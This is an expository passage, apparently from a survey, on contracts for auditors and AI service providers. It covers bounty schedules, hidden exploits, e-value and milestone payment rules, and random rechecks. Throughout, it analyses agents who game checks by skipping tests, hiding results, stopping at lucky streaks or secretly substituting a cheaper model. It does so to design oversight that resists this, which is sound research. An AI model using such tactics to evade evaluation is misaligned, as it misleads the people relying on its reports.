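More frequent leads can also hurt both sides. When promising projects produce leads more often, finding none is more discouraging, so an agent gains more from skipping work and staying hopeful. In one case, raising the chance of a lead from 35% to 40% per period makes the sponsor cut the research stage from three periods to two. The agent's earnings fall from 0.25 to 0.08, and the sponsor's fall slightly.

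### Hidden exploits

Li's main result assumes that a success becomes public as soon as it happens. That is doubtful in an audit, because the auditor sees an exploit before the sponsor does. If the bounty is 8 in the first period and 10 in the second, an auditor that finds an exploit in the first period would wait until the second to report it. It would also delay reporting under a three-test contract whose payments rose too fast.

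Li also considers successes that the agent can hide but can prove when it chooses. For a research stage of a given length, and without discounting, the best contract is still a posted schedule, but its bonuses never rise. It takes one of two forms. One pays the last research-stage bonus throughout that stage and then drops to the low level, and the other pays the same bonus forever. The constant bonus is always better if leads are no more frequent in promising projects than successes are in unpromising ones. Otherwise, it is better only when the project is likely to be promising.

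In the audit example, the cheapest schedule that never rises is a bounty of 8.4 in all three periods.

| What the sponsor can see | Bounty in period 1 | Bounty in period 2 | Bounty in period 3 | Auditor's rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits and leads at once | 10 | 10, or 2 after a lead | 2, only after a lead | 1.5 |
| Exploits at once, leads never | 8 | 10 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Exploits only when the auditor shows them, leads never | 8.4 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 1.7 |

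The case in the last row is probably the most realistic for audits. It has no rising bounties, and the sponsor still has no use for reports of leads.

### Unreliable leads, bad news and broken promises

A suspicious result is often a false alarm. If sound systems also produce leads, an auditor with a lead can still lose hope as it works. The sponsor must then pay more to keep the auditor working and decide how long the work should last after each report. The auditor also has more ways to cheat, because it can both skip tests and hide leads. Li has no general solution for this case. In one example where leads are only twice as common in promising projects as in others, a posted schedule of 10.36, 10.44 and 10.30 is still the best contract, though this result rests partly on numerical calculation. Li also proves that the loss from ignoring reports shrinks to zero as leads become conclusive.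 So if a contract that depends on reports costs anything extra to write and enforce, the posted schedule is better once leads are reliable enough.

A private result can also be bad news for the search, as when the auditor discovers a safeguard that makes an exploit very unlikely. Suppose such discoveries are common enough that testing without making one raises the auditor's hopes of finding an exploit, and that further testing is wasteful after one. Li shows that the sponsor can then offer a bounty that just covers the cost of each test for an honest auditor. The auditor voluntarily stops when it gets bad news, and it earns no rent. It gains nothing by skipping tests, because an idle auditor is never more hopeful than one that has tested and seen no bad news.

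If testing is still worthwhile after bad news, the main danger is that a hopeful auditor will falsely claim bad news to get the higher bounty a discouraged one needs to continue. Without discounting, the sponsor does best either to let the auditor stop after bad news or to offer the high bounty to everyone in every period. The second choice is better only if a success is valuable enough.

The sponsor must also keep its word. If it could reset the bounty each period, it would cut the bounty to 2 as soon as the auditor admitted to a lead. In an example Li gives, an agent that gets an early lead always hides it if neither side randomizes.

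Li sets the auditor's outside option at zero, so the development stage has another weakness when the auditor has other clients. An auditor that holds a lead in the third period expects to earn 2 × 1/2 − 1 = 0 from continuing, so it would leave for any other paid work when it is most likely to succeed in the audit. To match an offer worth 1, the sponsor would have to raise the last bounty to 4. An auditor without a lead would still not choose to test.

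### When the auditor has a better idea of the odds

An auditor may also know more than the sponsor before it runs any tests, for example because it has examined many similar systems and has a better idea of how common the flaw is. Gerardi and Maestri extend their model to an auditor that is either optimistic or pessimistic about finding the flaw and knows which it is when it signs. In this extension, the auditor again cannot prove its findings, so the sponsor needs to reward correct clean reports. They also require the same number of tests from both types.

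Suppose in the three-test example an optimistic auditor puts the probability of a flaw at 1/2 and a pessimistic auditor puts it at 2/5. If the sponsor knew which type it had hired, it would pay the pessimist more for a correct finding, because a pessimist needs a larger reward to keep testing. If the sponsor does not know, an optimist can pose as a pessimist to get the larger reward.

| Auditor's probability of a flaw | Correct finding / correct clean report, if the sponsor knows the type | Rent | Correct finding / correct clean report, if it does not | Rent |
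|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 10 / 6 | 5 | 14 / 6.5 | 7 |
| 2/5 | 14 / 5.33 | 5.6 | 14 / 6.5 | 6.3 |

Both types gain from their private knowledge, whereas in many models of hidden information the sponsor can leave one type with no gain. The optimist gets the pessimist's larger payment for a finding. With that payment at 14, an optimist could earn 7 on average by announcing the flaw without testing, so the sponsor has to raise the clean payment to 6.5 to make honest testing worth as much. The pessimist benefits from this increase because it is more likely to give a correct clean report. *Rewarding success and failure* (Khalil, Lawarrée and Rodivilov, 2026) also finds that the less optimistic type can gain from its private knowledge, in a model where the agent first learns about a project's cost and then carries the project out.

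Gerardi and Maestri prove that a single contract is best when the two types' initial beliefs are close. If the pessimist's initial belief is below the optimist's belief after one clean test, which here is 1/3, the sponsor does better by offering two contracts and letting the auditor choose.

If the pessimist's probability is 1/5, for example, both contracts pay 34 for a correct finding. The pessimist's contract pays 8 for a correct clean report. The optimist's pays 7 for a correct clean report and 16 for a clean report that proves wrong, though this is one of several equally cheap solutions. Paying for a missed flaw helps keep pessimists from choosing the optimist's contract, because the payment is worth more to an auditor that thinks the flaw likely. The rents are 17 for the optimist and 9.6 for the pessimist, compared with 5 and 6.8 if the sponsor knew the type. These figures do not depend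 on how common each type is. A sponsor that values a catch at 50 would lose money on three tests by the pessimist, so it would want to buy fewer tests from that type, but this version of the model doesn't allow that.

### When the auditor knows its own skill

In *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016), the agent knows its own ability, the chance that a period of work on a good project succeeds. The sponsor can choose a different length of work for each ability level. It can see success but not effort, and in the main model it can charge the agent money.

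Skill has two opposite effects on how long an agent should work. For any given belief about the project, a skilled agent is more likely to succeed, but its failures are stronger evidence that the project is bad. Suppose, in the audit example, that a skilled auditor's test catches an existing flaw with probability 1/2 and a less skilled auditor's with probability 1/4. Findings are provable, a catch is worth 16, and the number of tests is unlimited. A sponsor that could see everything would want three tests from the skilled auditor and four from the less skilled one, because the less skilled auditor's clean results are weaker evidence that there is no flaw.

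If the sponsor knew the auditor's skill but could not see its work, it could get the right number of tests by paying the full 16 for a finding and charging an entry fee equal to the auditor's expected profit. That fee would be 4.63 for a skilled auditor and 2.10 for a less skilled one. If the sponsor could see the work but did not know the skill, it would repay the cost of each test. Halac and colleagues show that testing falls short only when skill and effort are both hidden.

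With both hidden, a skilled auditor would pay the lower fee and keep the difference. The sponsor's best response is a menu. If 30% of auditors are skilled, their results imply these terms:

- For a fee of 2.69, the auditor gets a bounty of 16 on a finding within three tests. Skilled auditors choose this and expect to earn 1.93.
- For a fee of 0.56, it gets a bounty of 11.11 on a finding within three tests. Less skilled auditors choose this and expect to earn nothing.

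The skilled auditor runs as many tests as it should, while the less skilled one stops one test early. A fourth test by the less skilled auditor would be worth 0.13 on average, but to get it the sponsor would have to raise that auditor's bounty to 13.48. Skilled auditors would then have more to gain by posing as less skilled, which would add 0.35 to the rent of each one. Halac and colleagues prove more generally that the high-ability agent works for the efficient length of time, while the low-ability agent never works longer than it should and usually stops too early.

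A better pool of auditors can therefore find fewer flaws. If only 25% of auditors were skilled, the sponsor would buy the fourth test, and an audit would uncover a flaw 36.6% of the time. With 30% skilled, the sponsor drops that test and the rate falls to 33.4%.

Halac and colleagues call this kind of menu a sale with buyback because the agent buys the project and sells any success back at a price fixed in advance. With discounting, the low-ability agent's price rises over time. The sponsor could get the same results with penalties. In the example, it would pay the less skilled auditor 10.56 at the start and reclaim 11.11 if the auditor had found nothing by the third test. The auditor's final income would be the same in every case, but an auditor free to leave would take the 10.56 and quit. The bounty version meets the interim participation constraint if the outside option is worth nothing,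 but any better offer would draw the auditor away after two clean tests.

Unlike Li's rising schedule, these contracts still work if the agent can hide a success, because the bonus never rises fast enough to reward waiting. Halac and colleagues also say their method covers private beliefs about whether the project is good, the kind of private knowledge Gerardi and Maestri study.

Limited liability rules out the entry fees and the penalties. Halac and colleagues work out this case for agents who don't discount the future, assuming the high-ability agent should work longer. Both types then earn a rent, and the sponsor typically stops both too early. The low-ability agent still never works longer than the high-ability one.

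The early stop also depends on the agent's job ending with the search. *Learning from Failures* (2019), an earlier paper from the same group as *Rewarding success and failure*, studies an agent that then produces what it has researched. In that setting, the sponsor can reduce the agent's rent by asking for too much experimentation instead of too little.

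## Can a payment rule stay safe whenever the testing stops?

Every contract so far has limited the number of tests in advance, and most pay according to whether the flaw turns out to exist. Suppose instead that the sponsor sees every test result, the auditor may test for as long as it likes, and payment can depend only on the results. The sponsor then cannot tell whether the auditor stopped because the evidence was strong or because it happened to look strong at that point.

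When the auditor stops testing matters for flaws that only statistics can show. An input that reliably triggers a fault proves the flaw no matter how long the auditor searched for it. But some flaws depend on how often something happens, such as an AI model giving dangerous answers more often than its developer allows. In tests for these flaws, a run of bad luck can make a sound system look flawed.

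The payment rules for this case come from work on drug trials and AI services. In the drug trial work, a company runs trials to show that its drug works, and a regulator wants to avoid rewarding useless drugs. An audit fits this model if the auditor replaces the company and a flaw replaces an effective drug. This translation does not appear in the papers, so the audit examples below extend their results.

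### Testing until luck strikes

Suppose the sponsor pays a bounty for a result that is significant at the 5% level, meaning that a sound system would produce it at most 5% of the time. That limit holds only if the auditor fixes the number of tests in advance. An auditor that checks after every test and stops at the first significant result has many chances to get one by luck.

In *AV-AIVAT*, Li, Chen and Huang (2026) measured the effect using poker results from AI agents. They pooled 71,439 hands and shifted the results so that the true average was zero. From this pool they drew 2,000 simulated evaluations of up to 5,000 hands each. In each evaluation, a monitor recalculated an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every hand from the thirtieth on and stopped as soon as the interval excluded zero. This produced a false claim of a nonzero average in 1,227 of the 2,000 evaluations (61%), and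 half of those claims came within 59 hands.

Suppose an auditor earns a bounty of 10 for finding any significant difference, and the audit costs it 1. With a fixed number of tests, an auditor with nothing to find still wins the bounty 5% of the time, and loses 0.5 on average. If stopping early raises its chance of winning to 61%, it gains about 5.1 on average. With no limit on the number of tests, that chance would approach certainty.

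Statisticians can correct for repeated looks with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value simultaneously with a stated probability, so testing can safely stop at any of them. Li, Chen and Huang recomputed the 1,227 false claims with two such methods. One method rejected all of them and the other rejected all but one. But the second method is only approximate, and when used to monitor the full 5,000 hands rather than to recheck earlier claims, it produced false claims in 10.4% of the evaluations instead of the intended 5%.

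The correction also makes real effects slower to confirm. When the true difference was 0.1 big blinds per hand (the big blind is a standard poker bet), the approximate method detected it in 81% of evaluations, after a median of about 960 hands. The ordinary interval indicated a difference in 97% of them, but it also indicated one in 61% of evaluations where there was none, so its positive results are weak evidence of a real difference.

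### Prizes, costs and e-values

Even a valid 5% test can reward the wrong people if the prize is large. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) describes a company that knows its drug is useless and would have to pay $10 million for a trial. A useless drug has a 5% chance of passing the trial and being approved. If approval is worth $100 million, the company expects to lose $5 million and doesn't run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it expects to gain $40 million, and so does every other company with a useless drug. If there are twenty useless drugs for each good one, and 80% of the good ones pass, then 56% of the approved drugs do not work.

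The regulator can prevent this by tying the reward to the cost. Suppose an agent pays C for an experiment and receives a reward that depends on the data. An agent with nothing to find makes no profit on average if its average reward is at most C, or equivalently, if the reward divided by C averages at most 1. An e-value is a number calculated from the data that is never negative and averages at most 1 when there is nothing to find. Bates and colleagues therefore conclude that a contract gives no profit on average to agents with nothing to find exactly when its rewards, divided by the cost, are e-values.

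The result is useful because statisticians have already worked out e-values for many kinds of data, and a sponsor can turn any of them into a payment rule. For example, a noisy test might raise an alarm on every flawed system and on half of the sound ones. If the sponsor pays 2 for an alarm and nothing otherwise, the payment averages 1 on a sound system. An auditor that pays 1 to run the test therefore breaks even on average if the system is sound and gains 1 if it is flawed.

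An ordinary significance test fits the same rule. If a sound system wins a prize R with probability α, the prize is safe when αR is at most C. A prize of 50 times the cost is safe at a significance level of 2% or lower, and a prize of five times the cost is safe at 20% or lower. Bates and colleagues show that an agent that can choose any e-value but cannot earn more than R does best with an all-or-nothing prize at significance level C/R. The regulator does not need to know R, because the agent picks the right significance level for its own market.

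Bates and colleagues apply this to the US Food and Drug Administration, assuming that the trials cost a company $50 million in total. If the agency requires two successful trials, a placebo is approved about once in 1,600 attempts, so testing one pays only if approval is worth more than $80 billion. If the agency requires only one success in two trials, that threshold falls to about $1 billion. These estimates leave out lawsuits, damage to the company's reputation and insurers' reluctance to pay for doubtful drugs, all of which make testing a placebo less attractive.

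E-values also give the regulator the best worst-case result. If nearly all drugs are useless, any rule that lets useless drugs make a profit does harm, while a rule based on e-values does at least as well as holding no trials. The rule also works if agents dislike risk, because risk aversion makes them even less willing to take a bet that loses money on average. But risk aversion may also keep away some agents with good products.

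### Evidence that holds at every stop

A reward that is safe at each fixed date can still be unsafe if the auditor chooses the date. Suppose the sponsor pays 2 if the latest noisy test raised an alarm, and nothing otherwise. If a sound system triggers a false alarm half the time, the auditor earns 1 on average at any fixed date. But an auditor that can run two tests, and stops at the first alarm, gets paid in three cases out of four and earns 1.5 on average.

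The sponsor needs an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose average on a sound system is at most 1 no matter when the auditor stops. The auditor may decide when to stop based on everything seen so far, but not on the results of future tests.

Wald's likelihood ratio, which rises as evidence of a flaw builds up, is an e-process. On a sound system, each new result multiplies the ratio by a factor that averages 1, so no stopping rule can raise its average above its starting value of 1. With the noisy test, the ratio doubles after each alarm and falls to zero the first time there is no alarm, because a flawed system always triggers one. Three alarms in a row, which happen on one sound system in eight, bring the ratio to 8.

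Bates and colleagues use this idea in a contract with several rounds, up to a fixed maximum. The agent holds a license, which is the amount it may earn and starts at zero. Before each round it can cash in part of the license, leave, or pay for more data. Any payment is added to the license, and the new result multiplies the total by an e-value that the agent chose before seeing the result. Every plan for stopping, cashing in or reinvesting fails to make a profit on a useless product if and only if all the available multipliers are e-values.

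Suppose each round is one noisy test that costs 1, and the multiplier is 2 after an alarm and 0 after a quiet test. Three alarms raise the license to 2, then to (2 + 1) × 2 = 6, and then to (6 + 1) × 2 = 14. A sound system produces three alarms in a row one time in eight, so an auditor that keeps going after each alarm earns 1.75 on average. It also spends 1.75 on average, because it always pays for the first test, but pays for the second only half the time and the third a quarter of the time. On a flawed system, the auditor spends 3 and earns 14.

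Paying by the round saves money for agents with good products. In a simulation by Bates and colleagues with at most five rounds, an agent with a good product nearly always reached the largest license allowed, whether it paid by the round or bought all the data at the start. The agent that paid by the round usually needed fewer than five rounds and paid less.

*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) removes the limit on the number of rounds. The agent (here, the auditor) pays a single entry cost C and can then test for as long as it likes, though the sponsor may also announce its own stopping rule. When the whole reward is paid at the end, agents with no real finding make no profit on average under any stopping rule if and only if the reward divided by C is an e-process. For an entry cost of 1, the sponsor could pay the likelihood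 ratio at the moment the auditor stops.

### Milestone payments

A sponsor may prefer to pay as the evidence comes in. It then cannot take money back if the evidence later weakens, so it in effect pays the auditor for the highest level the evidence has reached.

Paying that highest level in full would be too generous. With three noisy tests on a sound system, the evidence peaks at 1 half the time, at 2 a quarter of the time, and at 4 and 8 an eighth of the time each. The average peak is 2.5, compared with an entry cost of 1, and each additional test would raise that average by 0.5.

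Chugg and colleagues offer a safe alternative. The sponsor chooses evidence levels a₁, a₂, …, aₖ, all above 1, and pays r₁ the first time the evidence reaches a₁, r₂ the first time it reaches a₂, and so on. The contract is safe if

r₁/a₁ + r₂/a₂ + … + rₖ/aₖ ≤ C.

The proof has two steps. The first shows that, on a sound system, the probability that the evidence ever reaches a level a is at most 1/a. Suppose an auditor stops when the evidence first reaches a or after n tests, whichever comes first. Because the evidence is an e-process, its value at the stop averages at most 1. That value is never negative, and it is at least a if the evidence reached the level, so a times the probability of reaching the level within n tests is at most 1. This bound holds for every n, so it also holds with no limit on testing. The result is called Ville's inequality.

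The second step is to add up the payments. On a sound system, a payment of r at level a costs the sponsor at most r/a on average, so all the payments together cost at most C, the entry cost. An auditor that stops early can only miss later payments, so it can't earn more than C on average, whatever stopping rule it uses.

Chugg and colleagues compare two schedules with the same entry cost of 1 and the same evidence levels. One spends most of the budget on the first milestone and the other on the last.

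| Evidence level | Largest chance that a sound system reaches it | Early schedule: payment | Early schedule: payment ÷ level | Late schedule: payment | Late schedule: payment ÷ level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 6.4 | 0.8 |
| Total | | 2.8 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

With the noisy test, a sound system reaches each level with exactly the probability in the table. Under the early schedule, the auditor of a sound system gets nothing half the time, 1.6 a quarter of the time, 2 an eighth of the time, and 2.8 an eighth of the time. The average payment is 1, the same as the entry cost, so if any payment were higher, the auditor could profit on average from lucky streaks. If the system is flawed, the auditor collects 2.8 under the early schedule and 7 under the late one. The late schedule can pay more because a sound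 system rarely reaches a level of 8.

The sponsor can also let the payment rise smoothly with the evidence. One safe rule pays the entry cost times (√y − 1), where y is the highest evidence so far. Another pays the entry cost times ½√y, which guarantees the auditor half the entry cost back after the first test, whatever the result. That refund uses up half the budget, because auditors of sound systems always collect it.

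An auditor with real evidence can also affect how fast the evidence grows. In the simulations by Chugg and colleagues, each of the agent's trials succeeds with probability 0.7, compared with at most 0.5 if there is nothing to find. Before each trial, the agent chooses a stake. A higher stake makes the evidence rise more after a success and fall more after a failure. The stake that gives the fastest long-run growth multiplies the evidence by 1.4 after a success and 0.6 after a failure.

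Patient agents do well with simple plans. If delaying a payment by one trial reduces its value by 0.5%, an agent that picks a sensible stake and never changes it earns at least 98% of what the best plan would earn under either schedule. If each trial of delay reduces the value by 10%, the stake with the fastest long-run growth earns only 63% of what the best plan would earn under the late schedule. A riskier stake, chosen to account for the agent's impatience, earns 87%. The protection against lucky agents is proven, so it holds for every stake in the simulation.

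Auditors find it harder to earn money from rare events, and safety audits often look for rare failures. Chugg and colleagues consider a similarly rare event, with an impatient agent whose trials succeed 2% of the time, compared with 1% if there is nothing to find, and who receives the whole reward at the end. With the stake their formula recommends, a single success multiplies the evidence by about 55, far beyond the level at which the agent would be happy to stop. The agent would do better with a smaller stake, and loses at least 29% of the best achievable value by following the formula.

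### When the sponsor ends the audit

Sponsors can end an audit early too, for instance because a release date moves or the first results seem good enough. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) studies this problem for a client that buys work from an AI provider. The provider can secretly send the client's tasks to a cheaper, worse model. The client sees whether each task succeeds, may leave after any task for any reason, and pays when it leaves. In an audit, the sponsor would be the client and the auditor would be the provider, who could choose between careful and careless work.

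Two simple payment rules fail. The first pays a fixed sum for every success. If the client leaves after the first success, the provider receives exactly one payment whichever model it uses, so it prefers the model with the lower cost per success. Raising the payment doesn't change this. In Velasevic and colleagues' figures for two older models on a coding benchmark, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on 61% of tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 50%. Opus cost about 3.4 times as much, so the provider would use Sonnet.

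The second rule pays only if every task succeeded. When both sides know how long the contract will last, this rule gets good work for the lowest expected payment. But if the client leaves at the first failure, the record always contains a failure, so the provider earns nothing even if it used the better model.

The rule that works compares how well the results fit each model. Let M be the probability of the results under the cheap model divided by their probability under the good one. The client pays a fixed sum B if M is at most 1 when it leaves, and nothing otherwise. Velasevic and colleagues prove that no other rule that works under every stopping rule has a smaller maximum payment, provided the client sets B at the largest value, over all the stopping rules it might use, of

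(extra cost of the good model) / (total variation distance between the two models' results).

The total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of possible results. If the most the client can pay is B, the incentive to use the good model is strongest when the client pays B for records that the good model is more likely to produce and nothing for records that the cheap model is more likely to produce. Using the good model then raises the provider's expected pay by B times the distance, which is why the distance appears in the formula. This increase has to cover the good model's extra cost.

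A small example from the paper shows why the all-success rule fails even when the contract lasts at most two tasks. The good model succeeds with probability 3/4 and costs 1 per task, while the cheap model succeeds with probability 1/4 and costs nothing. The all-success rule pays 2 for one success out of one and 4 for two out of two. The formula gives B = 4, which the client pays if there are at least as many successes as failures. The table shows the provider's expected profit with each model.

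| When the client leaves | All-success rule: good model | All-success rule: cheap model | Likelihood-ratio rule: good model | Likelihood-ratio rule: cheap model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one task | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| After two tasks | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| At the first success, or after two tasks | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| At the first failure, or after two tasks | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1 |

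Under the likelihood-ratio rule, the good model earns the provider at least as much as the cheap one in every row. This protection raises the client's expected payment from 2.25 under the all-success rule to 3.75, if the client always stays for two tasks and the provider uses the good model. The likelihood-ratio rule keeps the maximum payment as low as possible, but a different rule may have a lower average payment.

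An honest provider can also go unpaid through bad luck. In the example, a provider that used the good model goes unpaid a quarter of the time if the client leaves after one task. A longer contract could let the client withhold payment only if M exceeds 20. By Ville's inequality, an honest provider would then go unpaid at most one time in twenty, no matter when the client left. But the sum B would have to be larger, because a provider that used the cheap model would also get paid more often.

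To calculate M, the client must know how often each model succeeds. Velasevic and colleagues also describe a version that needs only the success rate the provider promised and limits the risk that a provider who keeps that promise goes unpaid. Each contract targets one cheap alternative and may fail to deter another, even one that is both worse and more expensive. In a test with public leaderboard data on Claude models, however, a contract written against one alternative deterred all the others.

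In an audit, the likelihood-ratio rule would reward ordinary careful work, whereas a milestone contract rewards only evidence of a flaw. But the sponsor would need to see some sign of careful work after each step, such as the auditor catching flaws the sponsor already knows about.

### Genuine data

An auditor that can invent alarms can reach any milestone, so the e-value contracts solve a different problem from the one Gerardi and Maestri study, in which the sponsor sees neither the tests nor their results. Ramdas (2026), in *Truthful and Admissible Principal—Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters*, assumes the experiment is verifiable and calls strategic data manipulation "arguably impossible to handle".

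The sponsor must also see all the data. Otherwise, an auditor could privately run several series of three noisy tests and submit whichever series it likes. If it runs eight series on a sound system, it has a 66% chance of getting at least one with three alarms, which earns the full 2.8 under the early schedule. The sponsor can prevent this by hosting the tests itself or recording each test as it starts.

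Li, Chen and Huang propose that an evaluator that stops early publish every result up to that point, in order and with gaps marked, along with the stopping rule and the earliest point at which it could have stopped. Anyone could then recalculate the claim, but this would not show whether the evaluator had altered the results before publishing them.

Genuine data can still mislead a sponsor who misjudges how often sound systems raise alarms. If a sound system raises an alarm 60% of the time instead of the assumed 50%, the early schedule pays its auditor about 1.28 on average for an entry cost of 1. The sponsor should therefore base the contract on the highest false-alarm rate that a sound system could plausibly have.

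It should not take the auditor's word for that rate. Ramdas shows that if the agent can state how noisy its measurements are, an agent with nothing to find may profit by understating the noise. The likelihood ratio also gives agents a reason to exaggerate. In one example, the agent reports the effect size it expects before collecting data, and as long as there is any real effect, its average reward keeps rising with the reported size. Ramdas constructs other e-values for which reporting the true size is the agent's single best choice. These contracts work for a fixed amount of data, and Ramdas leaves open how to get an honest report from an agent that also decides when to stop.

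### Money at stake

The entry cost can be a fee or, as Chugg and colleagues think of it, the cost of setting up the experiment, such as hiring staff and building equipment. But the auditor must not be able to avoid any of it by stopping early. Suppose the entry cost of 1 is the total price of three noisy tests at 1/3 each. An auditor could run one test on a sound system, collect 1.6 half the time, and leave with an average profit of about 0.47. The contract with several rounds prevents this by basing the reward on what the auditor has spent so far.

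If setting up the tests costs the auditor little, the sponsor has to charge a fee. Limited liability rules out both that fee and the deposits that would keep an auditor from leaving midway. Nguyen, Fallah and Jordan (2026), in *Incentive design in sequential statistical protocols*, study access to future tests as a different source of pressure. Their principal sees only the public results of past tests and can make its standard of evidence depend on that history. They show in a two-period example that such rules can lead the agent to work harder and be more selective about what it submits. They also analyze timeouts and find that future access to testing can substitute for direct observation of what the agent knows. A sponsor that commissions many audits could similarly make an auditor's next job depend on its record, though this has little effect on an auditor that does not expect to return.

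### What a clean report earns

Under milestone contracts, an auditor cannot profit on average from auditing a sound system. This keeps out auditors who hope to profit by luck, but it also makes an honest audit unattractive when the system is probably sound.

Suppose the auditor pays a fee of 1 to enter the early schedule, and each noisy test costs it 0.2. If the flaw has probability p, the auditor expects a profit of 1.55p − 0.35, so it enters only if p is above about 23%. The sponsor can lower this threshold to about 2% by multiplying the fee and all the payments by ten, but the auditor must then pay a fee of 10, which it will usually lose when there is no flaw.

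A sponsor that mainly wants reassurance can reverse the contract and pay for evidence that the system is sound. In the original three-test example, a flawed system passes each test half the time and a sound one always passes, so the evidence for soundness doubles with each clean test, to 2, 4 and then 8. The early schedule would pay 1.6, 0.4 and 0.8 for the first, second and third clean tests. An auditor that knew of a flaw could not expect to profit by hoping the tests would miss it.

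This reversed contract rewards an auditor for using weak tests. If each test caught the flaw only a quarter of the time, rather than half the time as the sponsor believed, an auditor that knew the system was flawed would earn 1.76 on average for an entry cost of 1. The sponsor would have to check the strength of the tests independently, for example by trying them on systems it knows to be flawed. The reversed contract also pays nothing for a finding, so an auditor with another buyer for the flaw would have an incentive to sell it.

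## What can the sponsor do if the truth never comes out?

Most of the contracts for auditors whose results are hidden depend on the truth coming out, but people may never learn whether a clean report was right. In that case, the sponsor needs something else to compare the report with. It can wait for later signs of trouble, recheck some of the work, plant flaws of its own, or hire a second auditor.

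### Paying on a noisy signal

The sponsor may later see a signal related to the flaw, such as complaints from the first year of use. Suppose this signal is correct for 80% of flawed systems and 80% of sound ones. The sponsor cannot simply use the signal instead of the truth in the one-test contract, which pays 4 for a correct report. A test raises the chance that the report matches the signal only from 0.5 to 0.65, which is worth 0.6 to the auditor, less than the test's cost of 1.

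*Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) corrects the payments for a signal whose error rates are known. Let e₁ be the chance that the signal misses a flaw and e₀ the chance that it points to a flaw in a sound system. If the original rule pays S(r, 1) for report r when the flaw is present and S(r, 0) when it is absent, a corrected rule pays

[(1 − e₀)S(r, 1) − e₁S(r, 0)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

when the signal points to a flaw, and

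[(1 − e₁)S(r, 0) − e₀S(r, 1)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

when it does not. In each state, the corrected payments average exactly what the original rule would have paid, so the auditor has the same reasons to test and to be honest.

In the example, the sponsor using the corrected rule pays 5.33 for a report that matches the signal and charges a fine of 1.33 for one that does not. Limited liability forbids the fine, so the sponsor has to add 1.33 to every payment, which means paying 6.67 for a match and nothing otherwise. More generally, if the signal is right with probability s in both states, the payment for a match is 4/(2s − 1).

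| Chance that the signal is right | Payment for a match | Expected payment | Auditor's rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 90% | 5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 6.67 | 4.33 | 3.33 |
| 70% | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| 60% | 20 | 11 | 10 |

The test is worth 4 on average to a sponsor that values a catch at 16, so it is worth buying only if the signal is right more than five times out of six.

In *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States*, the economist Zizhe Xia works out what a sponsor can get an auditor to learn with such a signal. If there are two possible states, any informative signal is enough, though the cost grows without limit as the signal gets weaker. With three or more states, some kinds of learning may be impossible to pay for.

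One of Xia's examples has three equally likely states, which in an audit could be a sound system and two flaws. Incidents occur in 5/8 of the systems with either flaw and in 1/4 of the sound ones. The sponsor can pay the auditor to find out whether there is a flaw, but not which one. For any report, the auditor's expected pay is an average of the possible payments, weighted by the chances of an incident and of no incident. Those chances are the same for both flaws, so the auditor expects the same pay under either one.

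Suppose a mild flaw produces exactly the same mix of signals as a 50-50 chance of a severe flaw or no flaw. Whatever an auditor reports, it then expects the same pay if it is sure the flaw is mild as it would if it thought the two extremes equally likely. No payment rule can therefore reward the auditor for telling these situations apart. Xia shows that the sponsor can pay for any feasible learning if no state's signals can be reproduced by combining those of the other states.

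The choice of signal also affects how much the sponsor pays. One signal might appear in 70% of flawed systems and 30% of sound ones, and another in 80% of flawed systems and 50% of sound ones. The second misses fewer flaws, but in the running example it leaves the auditor a rent of about 6.07, compared with 5 for the first. Xia proves that the first never costs the sponsor more than the second, whatever the auditor has to learn and whatever that learning costs.

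All of this requires the sponsor to know the error rates. If the sponsor pays 6.67 for a match because it thinks the signal is right 80% of the time, but it is actually right 75% of the time, a test raises the auditor's expected pay by only 0.83, so the auditor skips it. *Replication Markets* (2020), which deals with predictions about scientific claims, estimates the error rates from all participants' predictions across many questions. A sponsor with one auditor and one system has no such pool of predictions.

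The auditor must also be unable to predict the noise in the signal. If it knows which customers will complain, it can forecast complaints instead of looking for the flaw. A sponsor that repairs the system after the auditor reports a flaw may also remove the evidence that would have confirmed the report.

### Random rechecks

The sponsor can check the auditor's work even when it cannot learn the state. Suppose skipping a test saves the auditor c, the sponsor rechecks with probability ρ, and a recheck exposes a skipped test with probability d. An exposed auditor loses a payment W. An honest auditor earns W − c, and one that skips the test earns W(1 − ρd), so honest work is the better choice if

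ρ × d × W ≥ c.

If the auditor has to keep records that it cannot fake, a recheck always exposes a skipped test, so d is 1. If the sponsor rechecks one audit in four, the auditor must then stand to lose 4 for it to run a test that costs 1. For the three-test audit, it must stand to lose 9.5, because skipping every test saves it 2.375 on average. Under limited liability, the sponsor has to offer this money as pay, which honest auditors collect.

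Repeating the test is a weaker check than reading the records. If a repeated test always gives the same result, repeating it exposes an invented clean result only when the test would have found the flaw. The probability of that is 1/4 for the first test and 1/10 for the third, after two clean results. If the sponsor rechecks one audit in four, the stakes rise to 16 for the first test and 40 for the third.

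Rechecks cost money too, so the sponsor might prefer to make them rare and raise the bonus for honest work. Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues prove in *Clause for Concern* that if the sponsor can commit to a recheck rate, there is no cheapest contract, because rechecking less often and raising the bonus always lowers the expected cost. Suppose a recheck costs 4 and always reveals whether the auditor ran its one test. The sponsor pays a bonus only if it rechecks and finds the work done. If it rechecks half the audits, the bonus must be 2, and the expected cost per audit is 1 in pay plus 2 for rechecks, or 3 in total. If it rechecks one audit in a hundred, the bonus must be 100, and the expected total falls to 1.04.

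Real auditors would not accept a contract that almost certainly pays nothing but offers a tiny chance of a fortune, and real sponsors have limited budgets. Garbuz and colleagues show that a best contract exists again under either of two restrictions.

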